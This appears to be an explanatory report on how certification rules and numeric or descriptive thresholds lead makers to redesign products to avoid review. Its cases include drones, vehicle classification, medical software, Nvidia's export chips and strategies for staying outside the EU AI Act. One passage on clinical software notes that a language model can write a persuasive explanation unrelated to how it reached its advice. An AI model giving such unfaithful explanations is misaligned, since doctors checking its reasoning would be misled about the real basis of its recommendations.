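# How certification rules shape the design of AI systems to avoid re-review

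## What re-review is and why designers try to avoid it

For decades, governments have required official permission before anyone may sell cars, aircraft, medical devices and some security software, and they have begun to write comparable rules for artificial intelligence. Certification is a formal finding by an authority or an approved body that a product meets set requirements. Some laws call it approval, clearance or type approval. Re-review is a new assessment, full or partial, that a law requires when the maker changes a certified product or replaces it with a successor.

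Makers usually know the rules before they settle on a design. They can build the product their customers would like best and take it through review, or they can design it so that it needs no approval or so that an old approval still applies, as Boeing did with its 737 MAX airliner. Makers can also reduce the burden of review by lobbying for weaker rules or moving to a country that has them, but this report covers only design choices, because those change the product people end up using.

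### Four forms of control

Approval before sale is the strictest form of review. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts medical devices into Class III if they sustain life, are very important for preventing impairment of health, or may carry an unreasonable risk of illness or injury. According to FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, the maker of such a device must submit laboratory and clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness and may not market it until the agency approves it. FDA's *PMA Review Process* divides the review into a check that the application is complete, an in-depth scientific review, a recommendation from an advisory committee and a final decision.

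Type approval also comes before sale, but it covers a design rather than each item. Under *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), a national authority has representative vehicles tested and certifies the type. The manufacturer then issues a certificate with each vehicle it builds, declaring that the vehicle conforms to the approved type. One assessment can cover a million cars, provided they all match that type. To check that they do, the authority also samples production, at least every three years where no other rule sets the interval.

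American carmakers work under self-certification, whereas in Germany the same car needs a certificate from an authority. According to *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2026), a handbook from the US road safety agency, NHTSA, the government does not issue type approvals or certify vehicles. The manufacturer declares that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards, after taking "reasonable care", and sells it. NHTSA enforces the standards afterwards, and has run a compliance testing programme since 1968. Manufacturers must notify owners of defects and remedy them, and civil penalties can reach $27,168 for each violation.

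Registration is lighter still, because nobody assesses the product. The owner gives a name and address and receives a number. In the United States, registration for recreational drones costs $5, lasts three years and covers every drone the person owns, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's guide *How to Register Your Drone*. Recreational drones under 250 grams are exempt.

Each form encourages a different kind of design. Where a product needs approval before sale, its maker benefits from keeping it out of the strict class. Under type approval, the maker benefits from keeping a changed product within the old type. Self-certification involves no queue, so a maker has little reason to design a product to avoid one, though fear of recalls and penalties still shapes what it builds. Registration burdens the buyer, so a maker can sell more by sparing customers the trouble.

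### The life of an approval

The EU vehicle rules cover a machine if, among other things, it has at least four wheels and a design speed above 25 km/h. To get approval, the manufacturer sends drawings, data and test vehicles to one authority in one member state. If that authority refuses, the manufacturer may not apply for approval of the same type elsewhere in the EU. After approval, the manufacturer markets and produces the vehicle, and eventually wants to change something.

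At that point the manufacturer must report, without delay, any change to the particulars on file. The authority decides what follows:

- a *revision*, if the type still plainly complies and no test needs repeating;
- an *extension*, if further tests are necessary, if information on the certificate itself has changed, or if new requirements now apply;
- a *new approval*, if the change is too large for an extension to cover.

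These outcomes differ greatly in cost, so a modest improvement that passes as a revision may be worth more to the manufacturer than a better one that needs a new approval. Engineers who know how the authority classifies changes will design with that in mind. The authority must also verify that a passenger car type meets all relevant rules seven years after the last update to its file. An approval lapses if new requirements become mandatory and the authority cannot extend it to cover them.

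AI models change far more often than cars do. A developer first *pre-trains* a model, using heavy computation and an enormous body of text and other data to give it general abilities, and then *fine-tunes* it on smaller, chosen data to shape its behaviour. The developer also adds tools, such as web search or code execution, and safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. All of these can change after release without new pre-training. Anyone who writes a certification rule for AI must decide which of these changes count as changes to the approved product.

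### The designer's choice

Reduced to money, the decision is simple. A maker will redesign to avoid review when

redesign cost + lost product value < review cost + cost of delay.

Lost product value is what customers would have paid for but do not get. The cost of delay is the profit the maker loses while the product is held up.

In an invented example, a review costs 2 million and takes three months, and each month off the market costs another 4 million, for a total of 14 million. Redesigning the product to avoid review costs 5 million in engineering and lowers the product's value by 6 million, for a total of 11 million, so the maker saves 3 million by redesigning. Delay accounts for 12 million of the cost of review, and if the authority could finish in less than two and a quarter months, review would be the cheaper option. An authority that wants fewer redesigns may therefore achieve more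 by hiring reviewers than by cutting fees, at least where delay makes up as much of the cost as it does here.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that bringing an AI system into compliance with the EU's AI Act could cost up to €400,000, and that compliance could add up to 17% to development costs. These estimates cover more than the cost of a review, but they leave out delay.

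The inequality has no term for risk. The maker in the example might have avoided review by removing a dangerous feature, which would make the public safer. It might have moved the same feature into a component that the approval does not cover, which would leave the danger unchanged. Or it might have dropped a better sensor because fitting one would have reopened the approval, which would leave the public worse off. Each of these redesigns could cost 11 million. The other side of the inequality doesn't measure risk either. A review may uncover a fatal flaw or find nothing, and if the waiting product is safer than the one it replaces, customers spend three more months with the less safe one. The fact that a maker lawfully avoided review is therefore not evidence of either harm or safety.

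### The 249-gram drone

Small drones are an unusually clear example because the reasoning behind their registration weight limit is public. The limit determines whether a drone must be registered at all, rather than whether it needs re-review, but the designer's calculation is the same. In 2015 the FAA asked a task force, whose members included the drone maker DJI, which drones were light enough to leave unregistered. The FAA's *Task Force Recommendations Final Report* (2015) starts from an estimate that an object striking a person's head with 80 joules of energy has a 30% chance of killing them. For an assumed size and shape, the task force calculated that a falling 250-gram drone would reach a top speed of about 25 metres per second, when air drag equals its weight, and so carry roughly 80 joules (½ × 0.25 × 25² ≈ 78). Assuming one failure every 100 flight hours over a dense city, with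 a fifth of the people outdoors and exposed, it estimated less than one death on the ground per 20 million flight hours. It judged that risk acceptable and recommended exempting drones of up to 250 grams.

Four years later DJI launched the Mavic Mini, which weighed 249 grams. The design does respond to the danger behind the limit. By the task force's formulas, with size and drag held fixed, impact energy rises with the square of mass, because a heavier drone also has a higher terminal speed. A 300-gram drone would strike with about 45% more energy than a 249-gram one. A 251-gram drone would strike with less than 2% more, but would still be subject to the full registration requirement. A point where a small change in a measured property causes a jump in legal burden is called a *notch*. How much the 249-gram design improved safety depends on what would have flown in its place. If buyers would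 otherwise have flown 400-gram drones, the gain per crash was large. If DJI only removed the last two grams, there was hardly any gain. If the absence of paperwork drew in people who would not otherwise have flown, there may be more crashes in total.

In Japan, where the weight limit was then 200 grams, DJI sold a 199-gram version of the Mavic Mini. A company representative confirmed to the South China Morning Post that DJI had made it to fit the regulations (*Why is the lightest Mavic Mini only available in Japan?*). DJI saved the weight by using a lighter battery, which cut flight time from 30 minutes to 18. This is lost product value in the sense of the inequality, and DJI accepted it only in the country where the lower limit applied. The benefit was worth more than a registration fee, because owners of the lighter model did not need permission to fly above 150 metres.

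A redesign can also change a product's legal status without changing its risk. The AI Act covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy. In one of the many strategies that Yew and colleagues catalogue, a firm could place a person between an AI system and its effects, describe the system's output as advice, and argue that the result falls outside the definition. People tend to over-rely on such advice and pass on its errors and biases, so someone the system would have refused a loan on bad grounds may still be refused on the same grounds. This is a prediction, as Yew and colleagues found little documentation of firms doing this in response to the Act, which was still new when they wrote. A court also might not accept the firm's reading.

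### Avoidance, avoision, evasion and deception

*Lawful avoidance* means arranging a product so that a burden does not apply, in a way that the law's purpose allows. *Evasion* breaks the law, for instance by selling a device that needs approval and has none. *Avoision* lies between them. Yew and colleagues count conduct as avoision only if it complies with the letter of the law, runs against its intent and makes economic sense for the firm. Heavy penalties can encourage avoision. The AI Act's fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue make open breach unattractive, but firms still have a reason to avoid the cost of full compliance.

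*Deception* is getting an approval or an exemption by making someone believe something false. It is usually also unlawful, but it is worth naming separately because it corrupts the evidence everyone else relies on. Under the EU vehicle rules, an approval becomes invalid if it was based on false declarations or falsified test results, or if the manufacturer withheld data that would have led to a refusal.

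One design can often carry several of these labels. DJI presents its 249-gram drones as an example of its commitment to safety, but also lists the lighter rules that apply to them. In 2017 it argued that drones of up to 2.2 kilograms belong in the lowest-risk class, which makes it less likely that safety was its only reason for getting the weight down to 249 grams. The Drone Girl's *249 gram Mavic Mini* (2019) accepted the safety explanation but called it incomplete. A company can want a lighter drone both for safety and to qualify for lighter rules, and outsiders rarely have the documents that would show which reason was decisive.

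The law's purpose is harder to settle than the designer's motive, because a law can have more than one purpose. The task force chose 250 grams by reasoning about falling objects, but it wanted registration so that an aircraft could be traced to its owner. A 249-gram drone is the kind of product the exemption was meant for if the test is impact energy. But if the purpose is traceability, a capable camera drone that nobody has to register looks much more like avoision. The task force had agreed that its figure should be used only for registration, unless safety concerns required more. Regulators in many countries still used it for other rules, such as who may fly over people, and each added use gave the threshold another purpose against which to judge the same drone.

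DJI lists its Mini 5 Pro at 249.9 grams, plus or minus 4 grams, so manufacturing variation may put some units over the 250-gram limit, as DroneDJ's *Does DJI Mini 5 Pro drone actually weigh under 250 grams?* (2025) reported. An American hobbyist who relied on the listed weight and flew a 252-gram unit without registering it would break the rule. DJI printed the tolerance in its specifications, so it would be hard to show that the company deceived buyers.

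Some authorities have since lowered their weight thresholds. Japan's government planned to cut its limit from 200 grams to 100 after more capable drones appeared just below it, including the special Mavic Mini, according to DroneXL's *Japan wants stricter rules for mini-drones* (2020). Since 1 January 2026, Britain has required anyone flying a drone of 100 grams or more to pass a free theory test; the threshold used to be 250 grams. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Regulator calls on new and existing drone users to learn new rules* estimates that the change could affect up to 500,000 people, and gives clarity and safe growth as the reasons rather than avoidance. Between 100 and 250 grams, registration is now compulsory for a drone with a camera and optional for one without, according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Getting what you need to fly legally*. A camera doesn't change how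 hard a drone of a given weight falls, so the registration rule must serve some purpose other than the one behind the task force's calculations.

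## Fitting a product into a lighter legal category

Lawmakers and regulators can define which products a rule covers with a numerical limit, as the FAA did for drones, or with a description, such as a vehicle for carrying people or a system that operates with some autonomy. A designer can meet a description by adding or removing the feature it depends on, sometimes without changing much else about the product.

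### The PT Cruiser

American law sets a minimum average fuel economy for the cars a company sells and, for many years, set a clearly lower one for its light trucks. It does not require approval of each model, so a company that gets a vehicle classed as a truck avoids a stricter standard rather than a review. According to The Autopian, the truck class dates from the late 1970s, when regulators wanted to avoid penalising work vehicles.

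The Code of Federal Regulations' section *Light truck* (2007) listed several ways a vehicle could qualify as a light truck, including an open cargo bed, room for more than ten people or more space for cargo than for passengers. A vehicle also qualified if its owner could remove the seats with simple tools to leave a flat floor running to the back, a test the regulator intended for minivans and full-size passenger vans. Chrysler loosely based its PT Cruiser on a small car, the Dodge Neon, and gave it an ordinary car suspension and no four-wheel drive. It still counted as a truck because its rear seat came out and left a flat floor, according to NHTSA's *Average Fuel Economy Standards for Light Trucks Model Years 2008–2011* (2006).

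A Chrysler spokesman told Automotive News in 2002 that "the primary advantage" of truck status "is CAFE," meaning the corporate average fuel economy standards. The PT Cruiser got 27 miles per gallon, CBS News reported, when light trucks had to average 20.7 and the company's bigger SUVs got about 15. Counting it as a truck therefore raised the company's truck average and helped offset less efficient models, whereas it would have slightly lowered the average for cars, which then had to reach 27.5.

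A Sierra Club campaigner told CBS News that each PT Cruiser let the company sell one more "giant gas guzzler". Based on the reported figures, that is somewhat overstated. The law averages fuel used per mile, so a PT Cruiser at 27 mpg and an SUV at 15 mpg average about 19.3 mpg (2 ÷ (1/27 + 1/15)), which is below the standard. Offsetting five such SUVs takes roughly eight PT Cruisers. The one-for-one claim would be about right for an SUV that gets 17 mpg.

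In 2006, NHTSA changed the seating test so that a vehicle would qualify as a truck only if it had three rows of seats as standard, with the second and third able to fold or come out to leave a flat surface. DaimlerChrysler had suggested a minimum cargo volume instead. The agency thought a third row would be harder to game, because fitting one into a small car is expensive and reduces headroom. It also reduced the benefit of switching class by tying each truck's fuel economy target to its size. A hatchback reclassified as a truck would then face a target close to the one for cars.

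The old test had also discouraged a better design. Minivan makers had begun to offer seats that folded into the floor, which served the same purpose as removable seats but couldn't be reinstalled badly by an owner. Yet a minivan with folding seats risked being treated as a car, while a nearly identical one with removable seats remained a truck. The 2006 rule corrected this, but the three-row test did not become compulsory until model year 2012, so that companies could adjust their plans.

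Such changes can affect many vehicles. The Department of Energy estimated that the models likely to move from truck to car under the 2011 standards made up about 6% of light-vehicle sales in model year 2008. In December 2025 the government proposed dropping the three-row route to truck status as well. S&P Global expected this to reclassify minivans, and probably most three-row SUVs built without a separate frame, as cars unless they qualified as trucks some other way. One aim, according to NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025), was to give makers less reason to add features that buyers do not want. In the final version, *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), signed in September, NHTSA amends vehicle classification and blames earlier rules for distorting design. The final rule also loosens the program's requirements more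 generally, so the agency had other reasons to criticise the earlier rules.

### The Transit Connect

The PT Cruiser's buyers got a seat they could use and remove, whereas Ford's Transit Connect vans entered the country with rear seats but reached buyers without any.

The United States charged 2.5% duty on imported passenger vehicles and 25% on cargo vans. On a hypothetical $20,000 van, the difference is $4,500, far more than a cheap rear seat costs. From 2009, Ford shipped vans from Turkey with a second row of seats and declared them as passenger vehicles. Before the vans left the port, workers unbolted the seats, which Customs found took less than a minute. They then covered the footwells with a steel panel and laid a cargo mat.

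The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears customs cases, set out the undisputed facts in *Ford Motor Company v. United States* (2019). Ford began with seats much like those in its passenger version and then twice made them cheaper. The last version had no headrests, fewer support wires, cheaper fabric and bare metal where there had been paint. Before anyone ordered or built the vans in dispute, Ford had contracted to have all these seats removed and discarded.

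Ford won at first in the US Court of International Trade, which held in 2017 that customs must classify goods in the condition they arrive in, and that a cheaply made seat still counts as a seat. The court called Ford's conduct legitimate tariff engineering, which means designing goods to attract a lower duty. The Federal Circuit reversed that decision two years later. The lower rate applied to vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons", and the judges reasoned that they had to consider a vehicle's intended use to decide what it was designed for. The van shared a chassis with the Ford Focus and had windows in its sliding doors, which favoured Ford. But the fittings behind the front seats suggested a cargo vehicle, and the evidence of use suggested it strongly. Ford's brochures advertised 129.6 cubic feet of cargo space behind the front seats, and Ford had found in its own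 research that the van had little appeal for personal use.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Ford's appeal in June 2020, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Ford Motor Co. v. United States*. According to the Justice Department's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Civil Penalty Claims*, Ford agreed in 2024 to pay $365 million without any determination of liability, and the sum also settled claims that it had understated the value of some vans. Trade Law Daily's *Ford to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Violations Charges on Cargo Vans* (2024) attributes about $183 million of the total to unpaid duties and the rest to penalties. Ford must also ask customs for an advance ruling on certain vehicles it starts importing in the following five years.

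The appeals court did not decide whether the seats were an "artifice", although Trade Law Daily reports that it found they were. The court did refer to "sham rear seats", but it decided the case on the meaning of "principally designed" and described the provision as one of very few of its kind in which intended use matters. The case is therefore weak support for any general rule against features added for show. If the tariff had covered "vehicles with two rows of seats", Ford might well have won.

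Yew and colleagues conflate these two cases. In their table of precedents, Chrysler qualifies its vehicle as a truck by the distance between its wheels, then imports it as a passenger car and tears out the seats. In fact, Ford tore out the seats, and the PT Cruiser counted as a truck because its seat was removable. The error about the wheels may come from the law article they cite, since a blog summary of it, Written Description's *Dan Burk on Perverse Innovation* (2016), attributes the PT Cruiser's truck status to its "footprint". Footprint is the distance between the axles multiplied by the distance between the left and right wheels. It entered the light-truck standards only in 2006, years after the PT Cruiser went on sale, and it determined a truck's fuel target, not whether a vehicle was a truck.

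### When a person decides the category

The legal category of software that drives or gives advice often depends on the role left to a human. SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the system does all of the driving under certain conditions, and the driver must take over when prompted. California requires a permit to test or deploy a vehicle on public roads at Level 3 or above, but not at Level 2.

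The level depends on what the maker requires the driver to do, so very capable software can stay at Level 2 as long as a person has to supervise it. In late 2020 Tesla was giving selected customers an early version of software that could steer through city streets, part of a package it sold as "Full Self-Driving". Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that this version was a Level 2 feature and that the final release would be too. That kept the software outside the permit system, which requires companies to report how often a test driver had to take control.

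In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" had misled buyers. In February 2026, it dropped a threatened suspension of the company's sales licence after Tesla changed its marketing. The software stayed at Level 2, so the cars still needed a supervising driver.

Regulators have good reason to treat the two levels differently. An attentive driver can catch mistakes that would otherwise cause a crash, and a system that actually relies on one is a different product from a car that drives itself. But drivers tend to lose focus when they have little to do, so this safeguard may weaken as the software improves.

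American medical device law has a similar exemption for software that advises clinicians. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, such software is not a device, and needs no FDA clearance, if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or published guidelines. It must support or give recommendations to a health professional. It must also let that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

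To meet these conditions, a company can leave out image analysis, address a doctor rather than a patient, and show the reasons beside the advice. FDA's 2022 guidance also treated software as a device if it gave one specific answer rather than a set of options, which encouraged developers to offer lists even where only one treatment made sense. The agency relaxed this position in guidance issued in January 2026, saying it did not intend to enforce device requirements where only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

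An exemption of this kind can improve a product, because a doctor who sees from the displayed reasons that the software has overlooked a drug allergy can ignore its advice. It works less well if those reasons did not produce the answer. A language model can write a persuasive explanation that does not reflect how it reached its recommendation, so a doctor who checks only the explanation may not be checking the actual basis for the advice.

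### Three ways around the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has many more categories to aim for, and Yew and colleagues sort the possible strategies into three tiers. A firm may try to stay outside the Act's scope, qualify for an exemption, or fall into a category with lighter duties. They warn that courts have yet to interpret the Act and may rule out some of these strategies.

Putting a person between the system and its effects belongs to the first tier. A firm could also wrap the AI model in ordinary software. The Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so a developer might have a model process the incoming data and a simple set of rules produce the final answer. Suppose a model scores loan applicants and a one-line rule rejects everyone who scores below 600. The rule is not AI, but all the judgement and any bias are in the score. Yew and colleagues think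 a firm could argue that the whole product falls outside the Act. This argument is not strong, because the product still contains a component that infers scores from data, and a court could treat the model and the rule as one system.

The Act covers foreign providers if people use their system's output in the EU. A company could combine a wrapper with offshore processing by running its model abroad, passing the results to staff there and sending only the staff's decisions to Europe. It could then claim that no AI output had arrived. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, says that the rule on foreign providers is meant to prevent circumvention. In a comparable American case, Google argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to its processing of photographs on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the claim because Illinois residents had uploaded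 the photographs in Illinois.

The second tier concerns research and open-source software. The Act exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and it does not clearly exclude commercial research from the exemption. A firm could label a project as research, keep the findings private and later use the results in products. Yew and colleagues give several precedents, including Japan's use of a research exemption in international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year. The comparison fits only partly, because research is no longer the sole purpose of an AI product once it goes on sale. Datasets and methods are harder cases when they pass from a laboratory to a product team and nobody records the change.

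For open-source releases, the worry is that a firm gets the legal benefit while sharing little of value. It might publish a model that hardly anyone else can afford to run, or leave out the documentation and safety filters others need to use it. But the exemption does not cover open-source systems that count as high-risk, and general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for dangers on a large scale, do not get the reduced duties either. A firm can reduce its paperwork by calling a modest model open, but it cannot avoid the obligations for a high-risk hiring system that way.

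In the third tier, a firm accepts that the Act applies and looks for a category with fewer duties. Some strategies involve staying under a computing threshold. Another is to present a high-risk system as a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks. The Act treats several uses in education as high-risk, including deciding admissions and marking students' work. Yew and colleagues suggest that a company could face lighter rules by selling much the same product as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools. They add that this may already be happening, since some firms that describe their AI as general-purpose also offer it for education.

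That is weak evidence of avoidance. A chatbot that explains algebra is not high-risk merely because a school bought it, and a model described as general-purpose may really be general-purpose. Classification under the Act depends on the use the provider intends, and the provider's sales material counts as evidence of that use. A company that calls its product general-purpose while advertising it to universities as an exam marker would be in a position rather like Ford's, because its own brochures would be evidence against it.

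A provider can also describe the intended use too narrowly. If a customer then puts the system to a high-risk use outside that description, the customer may take on the provider's duties. Shifting the duties is reasonable when the new use is a surprise, but less so when the provider could easily have foreseen it and kept quiet.

Because little avoision of the Act has been documented, Yew and colleagues often argue from precedents in other fields, including the two vehicle cases that their table merges. Their taxonomy is useful for identifying where avoision might occur, but it cannot show how common each strategy is. Their closest example of current behaviour is lobbying by Workday, which makes recruitment software. The company has promoted legislation that would cover AI only where it is a "controlling" factor in an important decision. Such a rule would give the makers of almost any product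 a reason to add a human role.

### Article 6(3)

The Act itself contains a version of the same idea. It lists sensitive uses of AI, in fields such as hiring, education and policing, and normally treats any system built for them as high-risk. Under Article 6(3), as the EU adopted it in 2024, the provider may conclude that a listed system is not high-risk after all, if it poses no significant risk of harm and is meant to do one of these things:

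- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

Systems that profile people never qualify for the exemption. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate things like a person's reliability or performance at work. A provider can claim the exemption without outside approval, but it has to write down its reasoning before the product goes on sale, enter the system in an EU database and give the reasoning to any authority that asks for it.

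A recruitment tool that converts CVs into a common format is almost certainly doing preparatory work. One that ranks applicants by predicted performance is profiling them, so it remains high-risk whatever the provider calls it. A tool that summarises each CV in five lines for a manager is harder to classify. The manager makes every decision, but an applicant whose best experience is missing from the summary may never get an interview. A developer who wants the exemption has good reason to build a summariser instead of a ranking tool and to describe it as preparatory.

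Critics object that providers assess the risk of their own products, and Yew and colleagues suggest that the EU consider independent risk assessments. These would make weak claims harder to sustain, but they would also subject the CV formatter and many other harmless tools to outside review, and some small firms would drop useful products rather than pay for it. Checking a sample of the registered claims after release would cost less, though it would find mistakes only after people had been exposed to them.

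### Whether the human reviewer helps

These exemptions are easiest to defend when the person involved actually catches errors. Human review can still be useful even though people tend to over-rely on automated advice. Yew and colleagues accept that oversight measures like those the Act requires for high-risk systems can reduce this over-reliance, but they object that a firm that has escaped the Act would not have to adopt them.

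A little arithmetic shows what a reviewer has to achieve. Let *e* be the share of the system's answers that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right answers that the reviewer mistakenly changes to wrong ones. Then

error rate after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

If a hypothetical system is wrong 5% of the time, a reviewer who corrects 40% of its errors and spoils 1% of its right answers lowers the error rate to 3.95%. If the same reviewer spoils 3% of the right answers, the error rate rises to 5.85%, and the product would be safer without the reviewer. The more accurate the system is, the smaller the share of right answers a reviewer can spoil before adding more errors than they correct.

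The second reviewer also changes more answers, nearly 5% compared with 3% for the first. A company that cites frequent overrides as proof of real human control may therefore have a reviewer who makes the results worse. Very rare overrides are weak evidence too, since they could mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is reading its output.

Better evidence would come from adding cases with known answers to the reviewers' ordinary work, without telling them which ones, and counting the errors they catch and the correct answers they wrongly change. The test needs a normal workload, because a reviewer who may do well with ten minutes per case may approve everything with thirty seconds. It should also count serious errors separately, because a reviewer who fixes spelling but misses a fatal dose has not made anyone safer. None of California's Level 2 category, the American exemption for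 clinical software, or Article 6(3) requires a company to produce such figures before it claims the lighter treatment.

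## Staying under a numeric limit: cars, chips and training runs

A numeric limit leaves less to argue about than a phrase like "principally designed", because anyone can check whether a product is under it by measuring. Designers also know exactly how far they can go without crossing it. DJI's 249-gram drone is one product designed to stay under a limit, and economists can measure the same response across a whole market.

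### Japan's weight steps

Japan's fuel-economy targets for cars get easier in steps as the car gets heavier. For much of the 2000s, the target was 13 km per litre for a car weighing just under 1,520 kg and 10.5 for one weighing exactly 1,520 kg. A carmaker had to meet the average of the targets for the cars it sold, so adding a few kilograms to one model could lower that average.

When many makers do this, products cluster just on the favourable side of the notch, a pattern economists call *bunching*. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, looked for bunching in government data on every new vehicle sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013. The data list up to 1,700 configurations a year, each a version of a model with a particular engine, transmission and drive.

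Ito and Sallee sorted the configurations into bins 10 kg wide and fitted a smooth curve to the number in each bin, ignoring the bins that began at a step. The curve estimates how many configurations would have weighed 1,520 kg if there had been no step there, and the bunching is the excess above the curve. The extra cars would otherwise have been lighter, so Ito and Sallee raised the curve below each step until its total matched the actual number of cars. They assumed no car had moved up by more than one step, which probably understates the added weight.

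At 1,520 kg there were 3.75 times as many configurations as the curve predicted, and makers had added an estimated average of 115 kg to the cars that moved there. At 2,020 kg there were 8.5 times as many as predicted. In 2009 the government introduced a new standard with steps at different weights, and the bunches moved to the new steps. This shift is hard to explain by anything except the rule, because buyers' preferences for certain weights would not all have changed in the year the standard did.

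Ito and Sallee estimate that carmakers added an average of 110 kg to about 10% of configurations. The extra weight worsens fuel economy, which the rule is meant to improve, and protects people inside the car at the expense of anyone it hits. Assuming 5 million sales a year, Ito and Sallee put the safety harm at about $1 billion and 103 extra deaths over the lifetime of each year's cars. (Multiplying their inputs gives closer to 109 deaths.) The estimate is rough because they counted configurations rather than sales, so the death toll would be lower if the heavier versions sold badly.

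The target varied with weight because a single target for all cars demands a lot from the makers of large cars and little from the makers of small ones. *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* (High, 2018), a summary of the published version of the research, reports that the weight-based rule cost less than a single target would have. But it cost twice as much as a single target combined with trading, in which makers that beat the target sell credits to those that miss it.

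Bunching is less harmful when the threshold applies to the quality the government cares about. The United States and Canada have taxes and rebates that change at set levels of fuel economy. Slemrod and Sallee found that carmakers had made small improvements to tyres, weight and aerodynamics to get past those levels, R&D World reported. The changes were only as large as they needed to be, but they saved fuel.

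A regulator can remove the notch by replacing the steps with a slope, but the incentive remains. NHTSA did something like this when it tied each truck's target to its footprint, which gave larger trucks easier targets. Whitefoot and Skerlos (2012), in *Design incentives to increase vehicle size*, modelled how makers would respond to footprint-based standards. In 20 of their 21 scenarios, companies made their vehicles bigger. Science & Enterprise reported that the average vehicle grew by 1 to 16 square feet and fuel economy fell by 1 to 4 miles per gallon. These are predictions, and the range is very wide. They are also harder to check against real sales than in Japan, because on a slope the enlarged vehicles would not cluster at a particular size.

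### Nvidia's chips for China

American limits on AI chip exports are a form of licensing rather than certification. The government decides who may receive a chip, and nobody certifies that the chip is safe or meets a standard. The limits are still a useful example because both they and the chips' specifications are public, and because Nvidia redesigned its products twice in response.

In October 2022 the US government began to require a licence for chips sent to China that reached both of two limits. The first was a performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second. The following month Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers, which had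 the same score but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. The A800 could compute as fast as the A100, but its slower connections were a handicap when thousands of chips trained one model together.

The government dropped the connection limit in October 2023, so any chip scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence, including the A800. To stop buyers from combining many smaller chips, it also introduced performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Chips scoring below 4,800 were controlled if they scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

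Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 with a density of about 2.9, so neither condition covered it. Nvidia based it on the H100, which scores about 15,800, but switched off most of the computing capacity and added faster memory than the H100 had. No limit covered memory speed. Training a large model depends heavily on raw computation, but memory speed often determines how quickly a finished model can generate text. The H20 could therefore match or beat the H100 at some of that work with 15% of its score. The redesign was fairly consistent with an aim of slowing the training of Chinese models, but not with an aim of also limiting how widely China could use AI.

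In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, and that summer it agreed to grant some. In January 2026 it went further and replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 is well inside both limits. AMD's MI325X, which was already on sale, scores about 20,900, so the government may have fitted the limit to the chip. A product just below a limit is therefore weak evidence that it was designed to avoid the limit, unless the limit came first. The limits did come before the A800 and the H20, and both chips were worse in important ways than ones Nvidia already made.

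### Training compute

Some AI laws set a threshold for training compute, as other rules do for weight. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer that stays under the threshold avoids continuing duties. None of these laws makes developers wait for approval.

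For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 12.5 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they reach.

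Lawmakers chose compute because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and because a developer knows the figure early. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call for an estimate before the main training run begins. A provider that expects to cross the limit has two weeks to notify the Commission. Safety tests can't give a warning this early because there is no model to test yet.

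The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The limit is also less strict than the one for drones. A provider above it may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but cannot cite its safeguards in support. A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP avoids the presumption, but the Commission can still designate its model as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or reach, and the duties would then apply.

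### Four ways to do more with less

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four techniques that could give a developer a more capable model without a higher compute count. The paper predates the Commission's guidelines, and the American limit it discusses most was in an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The techniques matter as much as ever, but the law has since closed some of the gaps.

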